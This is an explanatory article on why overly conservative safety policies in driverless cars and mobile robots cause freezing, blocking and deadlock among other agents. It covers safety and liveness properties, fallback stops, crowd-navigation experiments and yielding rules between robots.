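# How overly conservative safety policies fail among other agents

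## What makes a safety policy conservative

A safety policy is a rule that an agent (a robot, a vehicle, or a program that acts) uses to choose actions that avoid causing harm. The policy is conservative if it avoids one kind of harm by assuming the worst of others, keeping wide margins, or stopping when unsure. Such caution usually just slows down a machine working alone behind a fence, but among people and other machines it can leave the agent stuck or endanger those around it.

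A driverless car in a country that drives on the right is waiting at a junction to turn left across a lane of steady oncoming traffic, with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. While it waits, it won't hit anyone, but it makes no progress, and after a minute five drivers are queuing behind it. Whether this is good driving depends on several things that people lump together under the word "cautious".

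### Safety and liveness

Computer programs can have the same problem. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of claim that a proof of correctness must establish. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most $b$ messages, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and $b$, which is true even if neither process ever runs.

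Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its exact form. They treat an execution $\sigma$ as an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if every execution that violates it contains a point after which nothing can put things right, whatever continuation $\beta$ follows:

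$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The car never touches another road user" is a safety property, because no later driving can undo a collision. "The car eventually completes the turn" is a liveness property, because however long the car has waited, it may still go. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The passenger's goal of getting across without hitting anything combines the two in this way.

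Some safety properties forbid certain movements of the car, such as entering the oncoming lane, breaking the speed limit, or driving into someone. The car can violate these properties only by moving, so a car that never moves satisfies all of them. Adding more properties of this kind therefore cannot ensure that the car crosses the junction.

The restriction to the car's own movements matters because "nobody gets hurt at this junction" is also a safety property, and a motionless car can violate it if a motorcyclist comes round a bend and hits it from behind. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock, where agents each wait for another to move, as a safety property.

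Liveness is a weak requirement. A car that turns after nine hours has "eventually" turned, and because any finite wait can still end well, no record of waiting can prove that the property failed. Setting a deadline changes this. "Turn within two minutes" is a safety property, because missing the deadline, like a collision, is a bad event that happens at a definite moment. Regulators tend to leave the deadline out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, requires them to keep appropriate distances and to adapt to the traffic around them, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow, but the clause sets no numerical limit on disruption.

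### Assumptions, margins and doubt

An example with invented numbers can show the separate sources of conservatism. Suppose the oncoming cars travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and are 120 metres apart. The turn takes five seconds from setting off to clearing the lane. The planner, which chooses the agent's next movements, permits the turn only if the next oncoming car could not arrive until some margin of time after the agent has cleared the lane.

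If the planner assumes that oncoming drivers hold their speed, and keeps a two-second margin, it needs a gap of 13.9 m/s × 7 s = 97 metres, and the car goes. If it assumes the worst case, that any driver might accelerate at 3 m/s² the whole way, it needs another ½ × 3 × 7² = 74 metres, and the car waits.

| Gap needed before turning | No margin | 2 s margin | 4 s margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others hold their speed | 69 m | 97 m | 125 m |
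| Others may accelerate at 3 m/s² | 107 m | 171 m | 247 m |

With a 120-metre gap, the car waits in three of the six cases. Someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell those three apart, but they need different remedies. Doubling the margin to four seconds is enough to stop a car that assumes everyone will hold their speed, while a car that assumes the worst but keeps no margin would still go. The worst-case assumption with a two-second margin prepares the car for a driver who reaches about 125 km/h by the end of the seven seconds. That is physically possible but hardly ever happens, so the designers need to ask whether the car should plan for it. Cutting the margin by half a second would not be enough, because the car would still need about 153 metres.

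*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) notes that a robot may still be some way from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it, because of its speed, its orientation or the obstacle's own motion. Calculations of which states are safe hold only under the motion models that the engineer supplies, so keeping a greater distance does not replace a sound assumption about what others will do.

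Some robotics planners vary their predictions and their tolerance for risk separately. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 works. One planner it describes predicts that every obstacle will keep a constant velocity, then marks each possible position as a collision or not. Another accepts more risk at moments further ahead, where predictions are vague. Designers can also express the safety margin as a limit on the probability of a collision, called a chance constraint.

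A policy also needs a rule for doubt, because the table takes the position of the next oncoming car as known. Suppose a parked van hides part of the lane. One rule holds the car still until the view clears. Another lets it creep forward a metre to see past the van, or contact remote assistance, the human staff who answer a driverless vehicle's questions from a distance. A third has it give up on the left turn, drive straight on and find another route. All of these rules are compatible with the same assumption and the same margin. Even a car with the least conservative settings in the table may therefore wait for hours if its rule is to stop when in doubt and the van stays parked.

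In working systems, the sources of conservatism can be hard to separate. If a planner represents its uncertainty as a wider range of places where the other car might be, that uncertainty takes the same form in the calculation as an assumption about the other car's behaviour. Shen and colleagues observe that planners that weigh risk depend on accurate prediction and may become overly conservative under uncertainty. An engineer who sees only that the car is waiting can't tell which source is responsible and may correct the wrong one.

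### When the surroundings react

When a car waits at a level crossing, the trains run to their timetable regardless, so waiting only delays the passenger by some minutes. Oncoming drivers, however, respond to what the car does. One may slow down on seeing it edge forward, while another may close the gap because it hangs back. The gaps available therefore depend partly on the car's own behavior, and a planner that doesn't account for this will misjudge what waiting achieves.

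The stopped car is also an obstacle to the five drivers behind it. If one of them loses patience and swerves around it through a cycle lane, the danger comes from the car standing still, and no rule about the car's own movements covers it.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) identifies two assumptions behind stopping when uncertain, that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Its collection of public incidents includes cases where the surroundings could not adapt. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, several driverless cars pulled over, as their safety response required, in places where they partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026 another car reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in the same city and, though it had not hit anything, blocked an ambulance until responders steered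 it away by hand. The collection draws on press and municipal reports and has no count of the stops that went well, so it shows that this kind of harm occurs but not how often.

### The fallback stop

Waiting for a gap is part of ordinary driving, whereas a fallback stop is one an automated system makes when it cannot continue. Standards call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. It may leave only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly thirty possible causes, including flash ice, a lost radio connection, and passengers who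 interfere violently.

Kröger and Brettin stress that a minimal risk condition carries the least risk available in the situation, which may still be a lot. The British standards body's January 2020 definition, recorded in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), refers to a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but its June version refers only to reducing the risk of a crash.

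The term "minimal risk condition" has a further ambiguity, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) addressed by splitting it in two. An attainable minimal risk condition is the best the vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system. An expected one is what the vehicle should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for shortcomings in the driving system. If the left-turning car's software loses track of the traffic after the car has edged into the junction, the attainable condition may be to stop where it is, across the oncoming lane, while the expected one is to clear the junction and pull in at the kerb. A company can therefore truthfully report that its car reached a minimal risk condition even when the car has stopped in the path of oncoming traffic.

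Stopping really is safe when certain things hold, and the list is longer than "the wheels have stopped":

- The vehicle stands out of other people's path, or they are moving slowly enough to avoid it. Kröger and Brettin regard the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place and a motorway lane as usually unsafe. In towns the difference in speed is smaller, and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles.
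- Others can see it in time and have room to pass.
- Nobody urgently needs the space, as the ambulance crew in Austin did.
- The place stays safe for as long as the vehicle remains there. Traffic changes, so even a stop on the shoulder can become dangerous, and somebody has to be able to end it.
- Moving on would be worse. With failed steering it may well be. With a car that is merely unsure about a van, it often isn't.

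The instruction "stop when unsure" can be safe at the stop line and dangerous three metres past it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) concludes that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings at all should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it ends well.

Judging a system also requires looking at its stops in total rather than one by one. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) considers how often a vehicle makes fallback stops, how risky the positions are, and how readily someone resolves the stops. The total danger is roughly the number of stops, times the risk per minute in each place, times the minutes until the vehicle moves. Mildly risky half-hour stops that happen daily can therefore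 add up to more danger than a rare stop in a much riskier place.

Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should perhaps not drive at all where its fallback stop would be unacceptable, even if it can handle the driving. For the left turn, this means entering the junction only with good reason to expect to clear it. Their analysis draws on two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and gives no measured values for the risks, so it is more useful for deciding what engineers should check than for judging how dangerous each kind of stop is.

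### Too conservative, or only slow

A long wait is weak evidence that a policy is too conservative. If the gaps really are too small and no better route exists, a car that waits three minutes is only slow. A British proposal of April 2026 takes this view of the left turn. The proposal concerns guidance on the United Nations' regulation for driverless systems, then in draft, which has a clause against unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the proposal counts waiting at unprotected turns as normal interaction, even though other road users must adjust their speed.

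A policy is too conservative when another available policy, one that assumes less, keeps a smaller margin or stops less readily, does better on total harm, or does equally well on harm and better on progress. In symbols, let $H(\pi)$ be the expected harm to everyone under policy $\pi$, and $G(\pi)$ the progress the agent makes. Then $\pi$ is too conservative if such an alternative $\pi'$ exists with

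$$H(\pi') < H(\pi), \quad\text{or}\quad H(\pi') = H(\pi)\ \text{and}\ G(\pi') > G(\pi).$$

An "available" policy is one that the designers could have installed and that the car could have followed with the information it had, so a gap that turned out to be safe doesn't show that the car should have taken it. "Total" includes the cyclist, the ambulance crew and the drivers behind. The better policy need not accept smaller gaps. If the car waits for a gap of 171 metres on a road where gaps never exceed 120, driving straight on and going round the block may get the passenger home with no more risk to anyone, in which case the original policy fails the test.

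European law sets a different standard. The Commission calls a risk unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. A car could easily meet this standard and still be too conservative, because another policy available to its designers would hurt fewer people still. The standard also doesn't cover the common case where an alternative policy would allow much more progress for slightly more harm. Designers who reject that alternative are not being too conservative in this sense, and whether they should reject it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

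Applying the test requires figures for the harm done by standing still, and these are scarce. The UN text requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach the stopped condition it needed, but not when it completes its fallback stop in an unsafe location or when conflicts with others occur during the stop. The engineering body SAE pointed out this gap in April 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records.

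## The freezing robot: when every path looks unsafe

A robot crossing a busy room may stop even though it could get through, because its planner rejects every path it considers. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a Caltech doctoral thesis (Trautman, 2013), also counts needless evasive manoeuvres as freezing. In one of its test runs, the robot swung so wide to make way for people that it hit a wall.

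Trautman and Krause (2010) argued in *Unfreezing the robot* that even a robot with perfect predictions would freeze in a dense enough crowd, because its planner doesn't account for people making room for one another. Many engineers had instead blamed poor prediction, thinking the robot would find a way through if it knew better where people were going.

### Predictions that fill the corridor

Suppose a pedestrian walks towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. The planner's estimate of the pedestrian's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres now, and this grows by 0.3 metres with each second that the planner looks ahead. The planner keeps the robot out of a band reaching two standard deviations to either side of the expected position, which should contain the pedestrian about 95% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

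| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Width of the band | Free space on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 3.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 1.1 m | 4.4 m | none |

Two seconds ahead, the band of predicted pedestrian positions leaves no room for a robot half a metre wide to pass. Three seconds ahead, the band is wider than the corridor, even though the pedestrian takes up no more room than before.

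The growth comes from the way such planners predict. Many use a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts a movement and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The future offers no measurements yet, so the filter predicts step after step without correcting anything:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top} + F W F^{\top}$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the spread of the forecast at step $t$, $A$ is the assumed motion (constant velocity, for instance), and the last term is the uncertainty each step adds because people speed up, slow down and turn. A crude model of walking makes this term large, and the forecast soon becomes useless. Trautman calls this an uncertainty explosion.

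The robot will take new sensor readings long before the three seconds are up, and each one brings the spread back down to 0.2 metres. Some planners therefore try to prevent freezing by holding the predicted spread at the level of the sensor's noise. Others use more detailed models of how individuals walk. In the corridor, holding the spread constant keeps the band at 0.8 metres, and the robot passes easily. Trautman accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse.

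### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Suppose four people walk abreast down the corridor towards the robot. Each is half a metre wide, with gaps of 0.4 metres between neighbours and at the walls. Half the corridor's width is free, but no single gap is wide enough for the robot. Even with exact predictions of where each person will step, the planner would find no way through.

Trautman and Krause put this in general terms. Let $f^{(R)}$ be the robot's path, $z_{1:T}$ everything its sensors will have recorded by the end of the run, and $J$ the cost of a path, which adds its length to penalties for collisions. A planner that knew the whole future could pick the cheapest path every time, and its average cost would be

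$$\mathbb{E}_{z_{1:T}}\Big[\min_{f^{(R)}} J\big(f^{(R)} \mid z_{1:T}\big)\Big].$$

Any planner that has to choose before it sees the future has a lower bound on its average cost. Trautman and Patel argue in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that this bound can be so high in a dense crowd that even the best possible planner freezes. Better prediction can only bring a planner closer to the bound.

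Trautman's thesis reaches the same conclusion by adding people to a floor of fixed size. When the robot knows everyone's path, each extra person takes up more of the floor, and the robot's best remaining path gets worse. Any uncertainty about the paths makes it worse still. The thesis says that the best path keeps getting worse without limit, but this is true only of an imaginary room that can hold any number of people. The mathematics doesn't show how dense a crowd must be before the gaps close in a real room, which is the useful question.

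The bound also depends on defining "perfect" prediction as knowing the path each person will take and assuming that path stays the same whatever the robot does. The bound doesn't apply to knowledge of how the four people would respond if the robot headed for the middle gap. The argument therefore rules out one remedy, forecasting people ever more precisely as if they were moving obstacles.

### A joint model of the robot and the crowd

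In the corridor, the two people in the middle need to move only 10 centimetres each to open a gap of 0.6 metres. Pedestrians routinely do this. In video from ETH Zurich that Trautman analysed, one person walks towards a group coming the other way shoulder to shoulder, and the group spreads out to let that person through. Such a crowd has a usable path partly because other people help to create it.

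Trautman and Krause treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and built a joint model, which predicts the robot's movements together with everyone else's. Other planners search for an equilibrium among the walkers. A planner could also predict that everyone will give way to whatever the robot does, but Trautman rejects this as dangerous because it treats the crowd as something the robot controls.

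They called it interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case walking paths, and recorded walks determine how smooth or straight the likely paths are. The model begins with a separate distribution for each agent and multiplies them all by an interaction term $\psi$:

$$p\big(f^{(R)}, f \mid z_{1:t}\big) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi\big(f^{(R)}, f\big)\prod_{i} p\big(f^{(i)} \mid z^{(i)}_{1:t}\big)$$

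$$\psi = \prod_{i<j}\;\prod_{\tau}\Big(1-\alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\Big)$$

The index $i$ runs over the robot and all the people, $f$ denotes the people's paths, $z_{1:t}$ denotes the observations so far, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The distance between agents $i$ and $j$ at time $\tau$ is $d_{ij}(\tau)$. $h$ sets how close is too close, and $\alpha$, which Trautman set between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly the model disfavours closeness.

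With $\alpha = 0.99$, placing two agents in the same spot multiplies the probability of that future by 0.01. The factor is 0.40 at a distance of $h$, 0.87 at $2h$, and close to 1 at $3h$. The factors multiply over time, so keeping two agents at distance $h$ for three steps reduces the probability to about 6% of what it would otherwise be.

To choose a movement, the planner draws many possible futures, each containing one path for every agent, and weights each future by $\psi$. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable future, then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation. In the corridor, a future in which the robot squeezes between two people who walk straight ahead gets a tiny weight. The two people are slightly less likely to each drift 10 centimetres outward, but $\psi$ gives that future a much larger weight, so it can be the most probable overall,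 in which case the robot heads for a gap that hasn't opened yet.

If one of the two people keeps walking straight, new observations gradually outweigh the robot's expectation that this person will move, and the robot goes around them. Trautman reports seeing this in live trials.

In a first test, Trautman gave each planner the start and goal of a real pedestrian in each of ten crossings from the Zurich video, then compared the planners' paths with the pedestrians'. The average path length was 370 pixels for the joint model, 378 for the pedestrians, and 403 for a planner that predicted no cooperation. Because the people in the video were making room for a real pedestrian, the test shows that the joint model predicts such openings, but not that people would make them for a robot.

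### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, put the question to lunchtime diners at Caltech. Their wheeled robot, about the shape of a human torso, with a tablet for a face and a sun hat, had to cross 6 metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. It moved at 0.3 metres per second at most. Cameras in the ceiling tracked the diners, and the planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. In about three months the team collected 488 runs, using five ways of steering:

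- A non-cooperative planner (126 runs) predicted each diner's most likely path, allowing for the several food counters the diner might be heading for, and planned around it.
- The basic joint model (89 runs) assumed a single goal for each diner.
- An extended joint model (108 runs) allowed for several goals.
- A reactive planner (80 runs), based on a widely used method called the dynamic window approach, drove straight ahead at the highest speed that it judged safe.
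- Six people steered the robot by remote control (85 runs).

The non-cooperative planner used a single predicted path for each person and ignored the uncertainty around it, so an uncertainty explosion can't explain its failures. This makes it a good test of the claim that more precise predictions are not enough.

The team could not let the robot run into anyone, so they counted near-collisions. If the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, the operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe. Trautman's thesis applies the same rule to walls. By this measure, 63% of the non-cooperative planner's runs were unsafe, compared with 28% for the basic joint model and 19% for the extended one. The table below is derived from the team's published counts by crowd density.

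| Unsafe runs, by density band | Non-cooperative | Basic joint model | Extended joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinnest crowds) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 (densest crowds) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
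| All runs | 80 of 126 | 25 of 89 | 21 of 108 |

The headline figures overstate the benefit of the joint models, because the non-cooperative planner met denser crowds. Nearly half of its runs fell in bands 5 to 8, compared with about a fifth of the extended joint model's. Judging by its rates in each band, about 48% of its runs would have been unsafe with the extended model's mix of crowds, so the extended model was roughly 2.4 times as safe, not 3.3 times. With the basic joint model's mix, the non-cooperative planner would have been unsafe in 43% of runs, against 28% for the basic model. That difference is still substantial, and the basic model achieved it with cruder predictions of where each diner was going.

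Modelling cooperation helped most in moderate crowds. In bands 2 to 4, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in about half its runs, the basic joint model in a fifth and the extended one in a seventh. Modelling cooperation raised the density at which the robot began to fail, but above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, every planner still failed consistently.

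Trautman and colleagues attribute the non-cooperative planner's unsafe runs to its route. Because it assumed nobody would make room, it rarely found a path through the middle and crept along the walls instead, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. In an open square with no walls to follow, the same planner might have stopped or made a long detour, and fewer of its runs would have counted as unsafe.

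The reactive planner looked half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and ruled out any speed that carried too high a risk of collision. It had no unsafe runs, but in crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre it froze until the room emptied. This is safety without liveness, though it happened partly because the planner could only drive straight ahead and so never tried to steer round anyone.

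The human operators never needed an emergency stop, though they found the robot hard to steer above 0.4 people per square metre and extremely hard above 0.8. The extended joint model was nearly as quick as they were at most densities, but all five of its runs in the two densest bands ended in an emergency stop. Trautman and colleagues conclude that the model performs comparably with human operators in crowds approaching one person per square metre, which holds for the time taken on completed runs but not for safety.

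Other features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Trautman followed within a few metres on every run, ready to stop the robot, and acknowledges that this probably influenced the crowd. Diners may have been making room for him as well as the robot. Trautman, who had helped design the joint models, also decided when a collision was imminent. All the runs took place in one room, with one slow robot, among diners who often stopped to photograph it.

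Not every model of cooperation solves the problem. The team tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method in which each robot assumes that the others will follow a fixed rule and do their share to avoid collisions. It works well when all the robots follow the rule. In the cafeteria, where tracking was noisy and the diners didn't follow the rule, the method sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight at the robot.

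### Does better prediction improve navigation?

The cafeteria study compared planners that differed in several ways at once. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) kept the planner the same and changed only the predictor. Their self-balancing robot crossed a lab space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. One predictor projected each person forward at their current velocity. The other, Social GAN, a neural network trained on recorded crowds, predicted the motion of the people and the robot together and supplied 20 possible futures at a time.

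The network predicted better than the constant-velocity model in all three of the team's scenarios. When three people walked naturally, its average error was 26 centimetres, against 39 for constant velocity. The errors were 28 and 33 centimetres when one person walked straight on and made no effort to avoid the robot, and 35 and 46 when one person suddenly turned back. Yet the team found no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to reach its goal.

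They suggest two reasons. The better predictor may not have been good enough to matter, because its error often approached a metre, which was still too large for such a tight space. The robot and the people also affected each other's movements. The network predicted a path for the robot as well, and whenever the planner chose a different one, the forecast of how people would move around the robot probably no longer held.

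These results only partly fit Trautman and Krause's argument. Better prediction brought no measurable gain, as they would expect, but the network was a joint predictor, and joint prediction didn't visibly help either. There were only 20 trials per predictor in the natural-walking scenario and 10 in each of the others, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran a larger version with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of people built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot moved between the tables. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people's movement. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, one assumed they would move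 at constant velocity, and two used models that allow for cooperation.

The team was less productive when the robot's predictions were more accurate. The robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest, and the team got more done with it than with either cooperative model. The robot that assumed people would stand still was the slowest and took the least direct paths, which Stratton and colleagues attribute to its poor predictions. Poor predictions can evidently make a robot too cautious, though improving them doesn't guarantee that it will move well.

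The team also measured how much each party did to prevent collisions. Scores were positive when an agent moved out of the way and negative when it steered towards a more direct collision. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and the people scored −0.04. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and the people scored 0.02. On average, participants in Michigan didn't make room for the robot at all, and those in Toulouse made much less room for it than it made for them.

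This is the most serious challenge to the claim that people will make room. It doesn't overturn the cafeteria result, because people absorbed in a task at a table may behave differently from people crossing a room. But a joint model that expects people to do half the avoiding, as one of the cooperative models in the study did, will be wrong in such a workspace. People also yielded more to the Toulouse robot, which weighed 227 kilograms, than to the Michigan robot, which weighed about 25. Size may explain the difference, but the two sites differed in too many ways for Stratton and colleagues to be sure.

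### Remedies that don't depend on people giving way

If people might not make room, a robot can try to avoid places where it would need them to. Frozone, which *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) lists among current methods for dense crowds, does this by predicting where nearby pedestrians are going and marking out a "potential freezing zone" where the robot would be likely to get stuck or be in people's way. It then changes the robot's velocity just enough to go round the zone, and limits how sharply the robot turns so that its sensors keep nearby people in view. Its developers combined it with a learned collision-avoidance method and measured over 80% less freezing in difficult scenarios than with earlier methods.

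The approach doesn't assume that people will cooperate, but it does require another route for the robot. When the four people fill the corridor from wall to wall, so does the zone, and Trautman and Krause's argument applies again. Frozone helps most when the robot can detect the zone early and still has a way around it.

Another remedy is for the robot to follow people. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot looks for people already moving in a useful direction and goes with them, using the space they open up. The other planners tested tended to get stuck when dense streams of people came the other way, and to move abruptly once stuck. Following avoids much of this without requiring anything extra of the people coming towards the robot, but the robot has to find someone who is going the same way.

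Shen and colleagues list freezing among the particular challenges of planning around moving obstacles and describe further ways to get a stuck planner moving. In one, a neural network sets intermediate goals. In another, the planner works out several routes that pass people on different sides, refines them in parallel and picks the one that scores best. Others reward the robot for acting earlier and more assertively. Shen and colleagues conclude that designers still have to balance safety against excessive caution and computing time, especially in crowds.

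Learned planners haven't removed this trade-off. Trautman and Patel replayed 181 short stretches of a crowded Zurich recording, each time replacing one pedestrian with a simulated robot. In almost half the runs, a dynamic-window planner took a path more than a quarter longer than the pedestrian's. Despite these detours, it came within 21 centimetres of someone in 24% of runs, which the pedestrians never did. A planner trained by trial and error took short paths but came that close in 17% of runs. The best version of the joint model did so in 5%, though here too the recorded people couldn't react to the robot.

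Simulated crowds can mislead in the opposite direction by making a careless policy look good. Trautman and Patel found that the best policy among one common type of simulated pedestrian is to drive blindly in a straight line, because those pedestrians get out of the way of everything. A robot that performs well among them may have learned only that people always move aside.

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* also notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report a controlled density, or don't test a method in crowds denser than those it was developed for. These omissions matter because a method's safety can change with density. In the cafeteria runs, the extended joint model was unsafe in 2 of 13 runs in the fourth density band and in all 3 runs in the seventh.

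## Deadlock between agents that both wait

In a deadlock, two or more agents each wait for another to move, so none of them does. This differs from a single robot freezing while everyone around it keeps walking. Suppose two delivery robots reach a doorway from opposite sides at the same time. Each has found a good path through the door, but both follow a rule to let the other go first, so both wait.

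In oscillation, agents keep changing course in response to one another without getting past. This is similar to livelock, the computing term for endless activity without progress. The 2025 thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* gives the example of two machines that repeatedly detect a possible collision and back away from each other.

According to the thesis, Coffman and colleagues set out four conditions for deadlock in 1971: agents need exclusive use of something, they hold what they have while waiting for more, nobody can take it from them, and the waiting forms a circle. Two cars nose to nose in a single-track lane meet all four, and one of them has to reverse. The robots at the door don't meet all four, because the doorway is empty and only their rule for yielding stops either one from going through and ending the wait.

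### Repeated yielding

Suppose the two robots act in rounds. In each round, each robot yields with probability $q$ and goes with probability $1-q$, independently of the other. Both yield with probability $q^2$, so someone moves after $1/(1-q^2)$ rounds on average. Both go with probability $(1-q)^2$, which makes the share of first moves that are clashes

$$c = \frac{(1-q)^2}{1-q^2} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

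| Chance of yielding, $q$ | Average rounds until someone moves | First moves in which both go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.5% |

If a round lasts two seconds, the most cautious pair in the table waits at the door for 100 seconds on average. In terms of $c$, the average wait is $(1+c)^2/4c$ rounds. This is about $1/4c$ when clashes are rare, so halving the share of clashes roughly doubles the wait. At $q = 1$ the robots never clash because neither ever moves.

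The trade-off is this harsh only because the robots are identical. If one yields with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.99, someone moves after 1.01 rounds on average, and 1% of first moves are clashes. Identical robots would need to wait more than 25 rounds on average to get the same clash rate.

### Agreeing on who goes first

The rule "first to arrive goes first" makes this difference as large as possible. The robot that arrived first always goes and the other always yields, so one of them moves in the first round and they never clash. The rule works only if both robots know it and agree on which arrived first.

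If two robots each correctly judge which should go first 95% of the time, independently, they agree in 90.5% of meetings, including the rare ones where both are wrong, which does no harm. In 4.75% of meetings both go, and in another 4.75% both wait, possibly forever. A cautious designer might tell each robot to treat a close call as the other's turn, but this only replaces clashes with deadlocks, so the robots also need a rule for breaking ties. "Give way to the right" settles a tie between two cars whose paths cross at right angles at a crossroads, but not a tie between four cars, because each has another on its right.

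A fixed ranking, such as "the lowest-numbered robot goes first", avoids ties but can favour the wrong robot. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) gives an example in which two robots would both head for the same goal. Robot 1 is 3 steps from it and 5 from the alternative, while robot 2 is 4 steps from it and 8 from the alternative. The ranking gives the goal to robot 1, so the team finishes after 8 steps. If robot 2 had been given the goal, the team would have finished after 5.

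A designer could also make the machine yield to everyone it meets. This settles who goes first when it meets a person, though people may learn to exploit it. But two machines that both yield will still wait for each other, and robotaxis that share one cautious rule can block one another.

### When both robots swerve

Many robots avoid collisions using velocity obstacles. The velocity obstacle that robot B creates for robot A is the set of velocities at which A would eventually hit B if B kept its current velocity. In each planning cycle, A chooses a velocity outside this set, typically the one that leads most directly to its goal.

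This method can go wrong when B uses it too, as van den Berg, Lin and Manocha showed in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*. In an example with invented numbers, two robots approach head-on and will clear each other if their sideways velocities differ by 0.2 metres per second. Each robot's planner predicts that the other will continue straight ahead, so each robot veers to its own right at 0.2 metres per second. The difference is now 0.4, twice what they need. At the next planning step, each planner calculates that the other robot's swerve is enough on its own, so both robots turn back towards their goals. This puts them on a collision course again, and the pattern repeats, even though they chose compatible sides from the start.

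The remedy is to split the responsibility. Each robot chooses a velocity halfway between its current one and one outside the velocity obstacle. Formally, the reciprocal velocity obstacle rules out every new velocity $v'_A$ for which

$$2v'_A - v_A \in VO^A_B(v_B),$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the current velocities and $VO^A_B(v_B)$ is the ordinary velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot now veers at 0.1 metres per second, which together is exactly enough. The formula still rules out going straight, so neither robot turns back. Van den Berg and colleagues proved that two robots avoid both collision and oscillation if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one.

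The proof requires the robots to pass on the same side. Choosing the closest permitted velocity normally ensures this, but in a perfectly symmetric meeting, the velocities to the left and right are equally close, so the rule doesn't determine a side. Van den Berg and colleagues distinguish oscillation from the "reciprocal dances" that occur when agents haven't agreed on a side.

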